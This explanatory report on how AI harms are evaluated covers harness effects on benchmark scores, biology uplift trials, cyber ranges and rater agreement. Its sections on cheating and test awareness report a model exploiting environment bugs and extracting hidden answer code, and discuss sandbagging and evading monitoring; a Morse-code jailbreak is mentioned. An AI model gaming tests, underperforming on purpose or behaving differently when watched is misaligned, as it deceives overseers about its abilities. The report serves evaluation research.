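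The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. People often discover what a model can do only after its release. The paper gives the example of a model that consistently provided bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody had noticed beforehand.

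### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the player has to work out without instructions. It tests reasoning rather than harm, but it is an unusually clear example of how much the set-up can affect a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026.

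The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The other harness also let it keep its hidden reasoning, and condense the record of the game when that became too long. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

The amount of reasoning also affected Astra's score, in a way a tester could not easily have predicted. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the best standard run cost $26,098, so spending more on the standard harness would not necessarily have shown what the model could do.

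OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

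ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair. The other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A rater has reason to use the standard harness to rank models by danger, but needs the other to find out the worst a model could do. Tests of dangerous capabilities under identical conditions could rank the models fairly and still score all of them too low.

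Companies also have different incentives in the two kinds of test. OpenAI had good reason to investigate a low score on a famous reasoning benchmark. But a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is good news for a company that wants to release its model, so its staff may be less inclined to check whether the harness was at fault. Goldstein and Sastry (Sastry worked at OpenAI) point out that AI companies may have the best techniques for eliciting capabilities but also have commercial reasons not to test thoroughly. They suggest letting outside auditors work inside the companies or giving outside testers the companies' own tools.

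### When the model cheats

Testers may also disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden methods as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

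The estimate depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model's score can depend on how testers count cheating. If a model solves three of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 50% when the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% when cheating counts as success. METR's estimates differ by much more because they depend heavily on very few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which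 helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether the model can write software as instructed. For a harm rating, however, that label is misleading, because finding code that was meant to stay hidden is a useful skill for a hacker. Counting the cheating as success could overstate the model's ability, because it may have completed some very long projects only because the test had a bug.

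METR had to rely instead on scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review didn't change any of its conclusions.

### When the model recognises a test

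Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would distort measurements of its propensities. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it could also "sandbag", doing worse on purpose and hiding a dangerous ability that would then appear after release.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model became more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. This measure of evaluation awareness could miss cases in which the model recognised a test without writing so. A model that mentions a test also doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, and one experimental run is a poor guide to how often released models recognise tests. The rise shows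 that awareness can increase during training, so a test that worked on an early version of a model may work less well on a later one.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

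That reasoning is plausible, but it makes test results hard for a rater to interpret, because good behaviour in a test may be a warning sign, just as bad behaviour is. According to METR, no ordinary test before release can settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For capability, testers can partly address the problem by training the model directly on the task, which should make it harder for the model to hide what it can do.

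### Better than virologists on paper

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Meta reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.0% for human experts. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

The experts' 22% is better than it sounds, because the scoring is strict. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. A virologist who judges seven out of eight statements correctly gets no credit. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, as they presumably would at work.

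Meta's other results give another reason for caution. Code World Model, which was built for programming, scored 23.8%, about the same as the experts, but it is unlikely to be as useful as a virologist to someone who wants to grow a virus. Meta also tested the models only on the 101 questions that need no images, so the experts may have faced a different mix of questions.

A high score is still evidence that a model knows a lot about what goes wrong in experiments, and that knowledge used to be hard to get. Researchers have to watch beginners try to use it to find out whether they can.

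### What happened in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial so far. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

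Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean that AI made people worse at the tasks, but there was no sign of the large improvement one might have expected from the virology scores.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even though few in either group finished.

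Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely as people without it to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI reducing the success rate by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. A fivefold or tenfold increase is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. The estimate should carry less weight than a planned result because the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

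The trial could easily have missed an effect that matters. Before it began, the team had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With the much lower rates that it actually observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference. (Other people expected too much as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, whose predictions averaged 12% without AI and 27% with it, according to Hong and colleagues.)

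The laboratory work was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and separate, simplified tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and combine the steps. It was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take a year.

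### Why the exam and the laboratory disagree

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed biology-related programming tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

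The two studies used models from the same period, but their intervals don't overlap. They measured different things in different people, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the physical work, since it's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading about it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

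Hong and colleagues offer two further explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Noticing errors mattered in the trial because the models often suggested incorrect materials and DNA sequences. Participants may also have used AI badly. Of those who had it, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, too, models alone often beat novices using models.

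These explanations have different consequences for a rating. If the obstacle is manual skill, a better chatbot may not remove it, but the danger could grow without any change to the model if people haven't learned to use the chatbot. Hong and colleagues didn't find that heavier users did better in the cell culture task, which counts a little against the second explanation, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

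All of these results come from old models. Participants in the laboratory trial mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Zhang and colleagues also used mid-2025 models, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, so 1.42 is more likely to be too low than too high for a current model, though nobody knows by how much.

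### Measuring uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues want studies of this kind to become routine. They propose that developers measure what they call harmful capability uplift. Each study would compare people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone)

A U of 1 means that AI adds nothing. For the core sequence in the laboratory trial, U is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.79. The AI-only group shows whether people add anything to the model's answers, though a chatbot can't do laboratory work alone unless somebody connects it to a robot.

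If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before, and would give it the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite U could easily be a false alarm. If 5% of people can do a task without AI, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a comparison group of 20 will succeed.

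They would accept some false alarms, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than investigating a safe one. They want researchers to decide in advance on the smallest worrying effect, then recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. They also want researchers to call a model safe only if there is evidence that the effect is smaller than that limit, since failing to find a difference isn't enough.

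How reassuring the laboratory trial is then depends on the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough to detect an increase of that size and effectively ruled it out, so by this standard it is good evidence that mid-2025 models were safe in novices' hands. If the limit is a doubling, the trial shows very little. A fivefold limit seems too lenient to me for a weapon that could kill millions of people, since even doubling the number of people able to make one would be alarming.

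Researchers also need safe tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and checking that performance on one task predicts performance on similar tasks. For example, they would accept a prediction that explains at least 25% of the variation, which could leave three quarters unexplained. Even then, researchers would have to assume that the relationship extends to the dangerous task.

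Trials also take months, and companies release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and repeating the trial only as a spot check or when the estimate is worrying. This would save a lot of time, but so far there are very few good trials to fit the formula to. The ones described here also suggest that benchmark scores predict performance on computer tasks much better than performance in laboratory work.

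### Simulated networks

Cyber-attacks are easier to test realistically because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer, but many tests still use separate puzzles. In one of Meta's tests, four models tried to break into ten practice machines, and testers gave them the answer to any step they failed so that they could attempt the next. The models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average but didn't break into any of the machines.

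A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to complete an attack from beginning to end. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses one for the 32-step attack that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed in some of their runs. A long chain is a much harder test than 32 separate puzzles. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each step right and couldn't retry, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. (Real models can often go back and try again, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty.)

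Cyber ranges can also overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. The designers of a simulated attack make sure there is a way in, but a well-run company may have left none. Meta lists other things its own cyber tests lacked, including software that detects intruders, barriers between parts of a network and staff who respond to an attack. Without them, a model that would set off every alarm in a real network can do as well as one that would stay hidden. Tests can understate a model's ability because a model that fails within the testers' limits on time and computing might succeed with more of either.

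There is also some evidence from outside the simulations, as OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. This shows that at least some of this ability carries over to real targets, though one case doesn't show how often an attack would work.

### From ability to use

Even a perfect capability test wouldn't show how likely people are to misuse a chatbot. Goldstein and Sastry divide that question into three stages. The first, plausibility, is whether anyone can use the system for a particular harmful purpose. The second, performance, is how well it serves that purpose, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is compared with the alternatives. The third, observed use, is whether people use it that way.

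A capability test can make a harm seem plausible without showing that the chatbot makes it more likely. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which drew policymakers' attention. But the study hadn't compared the chatbot with a search engine, so it didn't show that the chatbot was more helpful. Later studies that made the comparison had less clear results.

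Performance is easier to study for some harms than for others. Two researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model-written letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones. This was a realistic test of whether someone could fake public opinion. Nobody could ethically run a similar test for a bioweapon, or give a propaganda agency a new model to see what the agency does with it.

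Researchers who study observed use want to know who uses the system, what they do with it and how often. Companies can monitor their own services, journalists can investigate, and databases of incidents can reveal trends. Actual use may differ from what the test designers expected. In the 1980s, American officials feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

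The framework doesn't say how to turn the three kinds of evidence into a probability. Observed use is also hard to measure, because people who misuse a chatbot try to hide it and a developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. For a very rare catastrophe, years without an incident wouldn't show that a chatbot can't help cause one, because it may be that nobody capable has tried to misuse it yet.

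## Do raters agree when they judge the same thing?

Most of the disagreements described so far probably arose because the raters tested different things, used different tests or set different thresholds. But raters often disagree even when they judge the same chatbot answers on the same scale. Inter-rater reliability is how much raters agree when rating the same thing, beyond the agreement expected by chance.

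### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot answers. Each calls 10 of them severe, but only 3 of those answers are the same. The raters agree on 86 answers: the 3 that both call severe and the 83 that neither does. They would agree on most answers by chance alone. If each picked 10 answers at random, they would both pick about 1 answer and both skip about 81, so they would agree on about 82.

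Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.22

The raters' kappa is below 0.25, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When one rater calls an answer severe, the other agrees only three times in ten.

If each rater had called 50 answers severe and they had still agreed on 86, the agreement expected by chance would be 50 and kappa would be 0.72. Percent agreement therefore means little unless the reader knows how common each rating is. Kappa can also be unstable when severe answers are rare. If both raters had called 4 of the same answers severe instead of 3, kappa would have risen to 0.33. On scales with several levels, a weighted kappa treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

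The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. At an ICC of 0.3, 70% of the variation comes from differences between raters and from error. The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ, so the same raters will get a lower figure on a hundred similar answers than on a mixture of harmless and lethal ones.

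Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can fall below zero if raters have different standards. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they always disagree, but two scores drawn at random from all their ratings would differ only about half the time. Alpha is then about 1 − 1/0.5, or −1.

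### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers. The researchers wrote the messages to the chatbots as imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers.

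The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described every score.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
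|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every figure for a single rater is well below that. Krippendorff advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67.

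The answers may not have differed much in harm, which could partly explain why agreement on it was low. They all came from well-known models, and each psychiatrist's average scores for harm were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed more if the set had included plainly lethal advice. But a rater who compares leading chatbots has to work with answers like the ones in this set.

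The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished between severity and likelihood: their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.914. A grid like Common Sense Media's relies on raters being able to judge the two separately. If they can't, combining the scores mostly counts one judgement twice.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed most where the stakes were highest. On average, a rating differed from the mean of the three ratings by 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The six answers with the widest disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points, though, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26, so the pattern is probably real but fairly weak.

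### Philosophy or error?

Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. If carelessness alone explained the disagreement, each psychiatrist would have scored higher than the others about equally often. On boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot states its limits, A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13, with C giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers.

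Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally rated it well if it avoided direct harm. B cared most about whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made someone close the chat. C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances that a chatbot can't see, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the chatbot not pose as a therapist and that it suggest professional help.

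The team concludes that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that averaging them produces a score nobody believes in. If A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the chatbot gave a partial disclaimer but was still a little too directive, and neither rater thinks that. The team also doubts that more training would help. There may be no correct answer for the raters to discover (B said, "There's no blood test for a good response"), and long discussions might only make them conform.

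This is a persuasive explanation of why A and C differed on boundaries, but the rubric may also have contributed. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 needs a clear statement of the chatbot's role. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. A and C may have decided differently how to score such an answer. If the rubric had asked separately whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help, they would probably have agreed on most of the facts and differed only on how much each one matters.

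The paper also contradicts itself about C's view of harm. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood indicate that C saw the least harm of the three raters. The discussion interprets the same numbers as showing that C saw the most harm and was consistently strict. If the raters followed the rubric, C found the answers inadequate but mostly harmless, which is also a coherent view but not the one the paper describes.

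The study had only three raters, each with a different philosophy, so we can't tell whether a difference in ratings reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only afterwards. None of them rated the same answer twice, so we also don't know how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof", which seems right, because it shows that qualified people with a shared rubric can fail to agree, but not how much psychiatrists in general would disagree.

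It is also weak evidence about other fields. Psychiatrists have long disagreed about real patients. In trials of their main diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Chemists would probably agree more often about whether instructions would produce a poison, since they could in principle check.

### Harms that raters have to imagine

The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications think of ways their product could hurt someone. Participants listed 989 possible harms from four applications, including an article summariser and a mathematics tutor. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms. Each harm went to three of them, who marked on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that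 it would be severe.

The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One of the harms was that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave it 3 and 4 may have known more about how journalists use such tools. More generally, they think people's backgrounds and experience shape what they see as harmful, and that better raters wouldn't remove the problem. They would like the people an application might affect to take part in the rating.

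The raters may have disagreed partly because the question was vague. They had to say whether a harm was "likely to occur for this stakeholder", which could mean that it happens to one journalist in a hundred or to most of them. They also had to imagine how people would use a product that was still a prototype, a difficulty similar to the one faced by panels that forecast future harm. The low agreement also weakens the study's other findings. The tool helped people think of more harms, but not of detectably more severe ones. Raters who barely agree on severity could easily miss a modest difference.

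### A long-used scale for software flaws

Security teams have long dealt with this problem. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The rater answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the flaw exposes data, and a formula turns the answers into a score. This looks much more objective than asking whether a chatbot's reply is empathetic.

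Yet Dark Reading's *Discrepancies Discovered in Vulnerability Severity Ratings* describes a flaw in Windows that Microsoft scored 7.5, or "high", and the US standards agency NIST scored 9.1, or "critical". The public database listed no reason for the difference. Under version 3.1 of the formula, a flaw that any stranger can exploit over a network scores 7.5 if it only shuts a service down and 9.1 if it also exposes all the data, so a disagreement about data exposure could explain the whole gap. A researcher at VulnCheck, the security company that found the example, warned that teams with few staff may fix the wrong flaws first.

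Raters also disagree with themselves, which makes them less likely to agree with each other. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of these changed at least one severity level. The share of ratings that changed could be much lower. If everyone had rated five flaws and had a 20% chance of changing each rating, about 67% of people would have changed at least one.

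In the same survey, 85% of the raters found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. An inconsistent score can be useful because a team with thousands of flaws to fix needs some order to work in, and a rough order may be better than none. The score is less suitable for rules that treat an 8.9 differently from a 9.0.

Some organisations score more consistently than others. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares scores from different sources and finds that the software company Oracle scores consistently, with enough data on Oracle to make this fairly certain. NIST (2022) examined the separate question of whether the score is valid by testing whether the formula captures the expert opinion of its maintainers.

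### How small differences become different levels

Raters can agree on nearly every detail and still reach different overall grades. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although its scale measures how well developers have engineered an AI agent rather than the harm it could cause. Judges rate 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent can run forever and whether it waits for approval before doing something consequential. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7.

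The team applied the scale to 30 public software projects. Most were too large for the judges to read in full, so a program selected an evidence file of up to 90,000 characters from each. While developing the method, the team changed how the program selected the evidence, and new panels of judges rated 22 of the projects again.

| | New panel, same evidence file | New panel, changed evidence file |
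|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the ratings of features | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Projects given the same level | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Kappa for the levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |

An alpha of 0.812 is good by the usual standards, but the panels' levels matched hardly more often than they would by chance. The main reason is that alpha leaves out any feature that only one of the panels rated. With the changed files, both panels rated only 647 of the 871 features they could be compared on. If the instructions for running a project were missing from one evidence file, the judges left that feature blank. The blank didn't count toward alpha, but it could affect the project's level, because a project stays at level 0 if judges can't check one of four basic features.

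Strict rules magnify small differences between raters even when nothing is missing. Any one of nine of the 40 features can keep a project's rating low. If two panels had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each of the nine, they would agree on all nine only 63% of the time. Grades set by the worst factor have the same weakness, and so do danger levels based on what a company can't rule out.

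Raters can also agree well overall but poorly on particular features. Among the three judges on the original panel, alpha was 0.854 for all the features together, but only 0.22 for whether the agent reports its errors and 0.37 for whether it keeps outside text separate from its instructions. Both are among the nine features that can keep a project's rating low.

Each panel of judges consisted of three copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude, nearly all of them the same version. Copies of one model presumably share many blind spots, so their high agreement is weaker evidence than the same figure from three independent experts. Naik and colleagues, who developed the scale and ran the study themselves, acknowledge that they have no human ratings for comparison. They also adopted the rule for missing evidence after seeing their first results, and a different rule might have produced steadier levels.

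### Do AI judges agree with people?

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, so many scores already depend on them. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* tests whether their judgements match people's. Seventeen pairs of students gave 984 prompts to three small models and ranked the three answers to each prompt by harmfulness, giving harmless answers a 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 then did the same ranking.

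Alpha isn't suitable here because the same number can mean different things in different rankings. In the ranking "1, 2, 3", the 1 marks the least harmful answer, but in "0, 0, 1" it marks the most harmful. The study therefore uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top item in two rankings, then the top two items, and so on. Identical rankings score 1.

The large models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with each other but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. These scores aren't corrected for chance, which matters a lot with only three answers to rank. Two judges who ranked all three at random would average about 0.67 if each step in the ranking counted equally. This isn't an exact benchmark, because random rankings with zeros would score differently, but a score of 0.60 doesn't mean 60% agreement. The scores are more useful for comparing one pair of judges with another.

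Two of the researchers also ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts. Their overlap was 0.66 with the students and 0.44 to 0.57 with the AI judges. Claude's overlap with the students on those prompts was 0.67, so by this measure it matched the students as well as the researchers did. The AI judges also called fewer answers harmful than people did. The gap was smallest for one small model's answers, where the students called 61% harmful and Claude called 56% harmful. A rating that relies on such judges could therefore make every chatbot look safer than people would judge it to be.

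These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result also depends on the task. Emmerson and colleagues' AI markers did about as well as human ones. Naik and colleagues cite research in which AI judges came close to human agreement on some of ten software engineering tasks and fell far short on others. In that research, agreement between models predicted agreement with people, so it can help show which tasks suit AI judges, but it can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

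### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to give all raters the same evidence. Naik and colleagues also made new evidence files for nine projects, which put safety-related code first. Using the new files changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, whereas using a new panel with the same files changed only 6. These results come from AI judges of one family, but the principle probably holds for people too. For a chatbot, the file would include the model version, settings, prompts and full replies. Raters may then agree because they are all missing the same information, so someone should check separately what the file leaves out.

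There is little direct evidence here that anchored examples, which show raters what each score looks like, improve agreement. The psychiatrists had practice examples and a rubric that gave percentages for likelihood (a 4 meant a chance of 1% to 20%), and they still agreed poorly. But there was no comparison group without these aids, so they might have done worse without them. Questions with factual answers would probably help more than longer descriptions of "moderate" harm, though CVSS's record suggests that they won't eliminate disagreement either.

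Raters can also compare two answers and say which is more harmful. This should help when raters differ only in strictness, because A and C could pick the same answer even if A gives it a 4 and C gives it a 2. The benefit is unproven, since none of the studies here tested comparisons against scores with the same raters. Naik and colleagues cite a finding that AI judges often change their verdict when the order of the two answers changes. Testers can ask in both orders and discard verdicts that change. Even reliable comparisons only rank the answers, without showing how harmful each one is.

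Adding raters makes an average more stable. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC was 0.269 for one rater and 0.525 for the average of three. By the standard formula for averages, nine similar psychiatrists would be needed to reach 0.75, the usual mark for excellent reliability, and 32 to reach it on boundaries. A larger panel would be worthwhile if the disagreement were mostly noise. If the disagreement is about values, the average would be more precise, but the psychiatrists' views would still conflict and the result would depend on who was on the panel.

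Publishing the spread of scores lets readers see how much raters disagree. Jafari and colleagues want every study to report its reliability and its raters' professional outlooks. They also suggest asking raters to state their outlook before they begin, keeping scores separate by outlook, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review. Nobody has yet shown that these steps lead to better decisions. Published ranges can also be unstable. With the changed evidence files, the ranges that Naik and colleagues calculated for each project's level matched in only 10 of 22 cases. Still, a parent who reads that one psychiatrist gave a chatbot a 4 and another gave it a 2, along with their reasons, can decide whose standard is closer to her own, which she couldn't do if she saw only the average of 3.

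## Can expert panels estimate harms that have not happened?

The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot answers could read those answers, but someone rating a chatbot's potential to help cause an epidemic has no such epidemic to examine. Counting past cases doesn't help either. Nobody seems to have reported an epidemic that a chatbot helped cause since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the chance is the same every year, four years without a case are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of anything from zero to about 53%.

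Ratings of serious harm rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' estimates of something nobody can measure directly. An ordinary committee's estimate might reflect only the chair's opinion, or average the answers of members who interpreted the question differently.

### Three ways to question a panel

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, without ever meeting, and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert may then revise. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change her mind without embarrassment. The feedback also helps people notice when they have misread a question. But if the answers converge,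 the organisers can't easily tell whether the arguments were good or people just disliked being outliers.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and write down a private estimate. They then see the group's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who draws out disagreements without trying to settle them. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. Live discussion exposes misunderstandings better than written comments do, because people can ask each other what they meant. But it also brings back some of the influence of rank and eloquence that Delphi removes.

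SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, used IDEA to estimate the damage from AI-assisted ransomware attacks on small companies. According to its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, nine cybersecurity experts took part, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) led the discussion. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. Estimating just one of the nine scenarios cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so SaferAI tested whether language models could make the estimates instead. The models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative.

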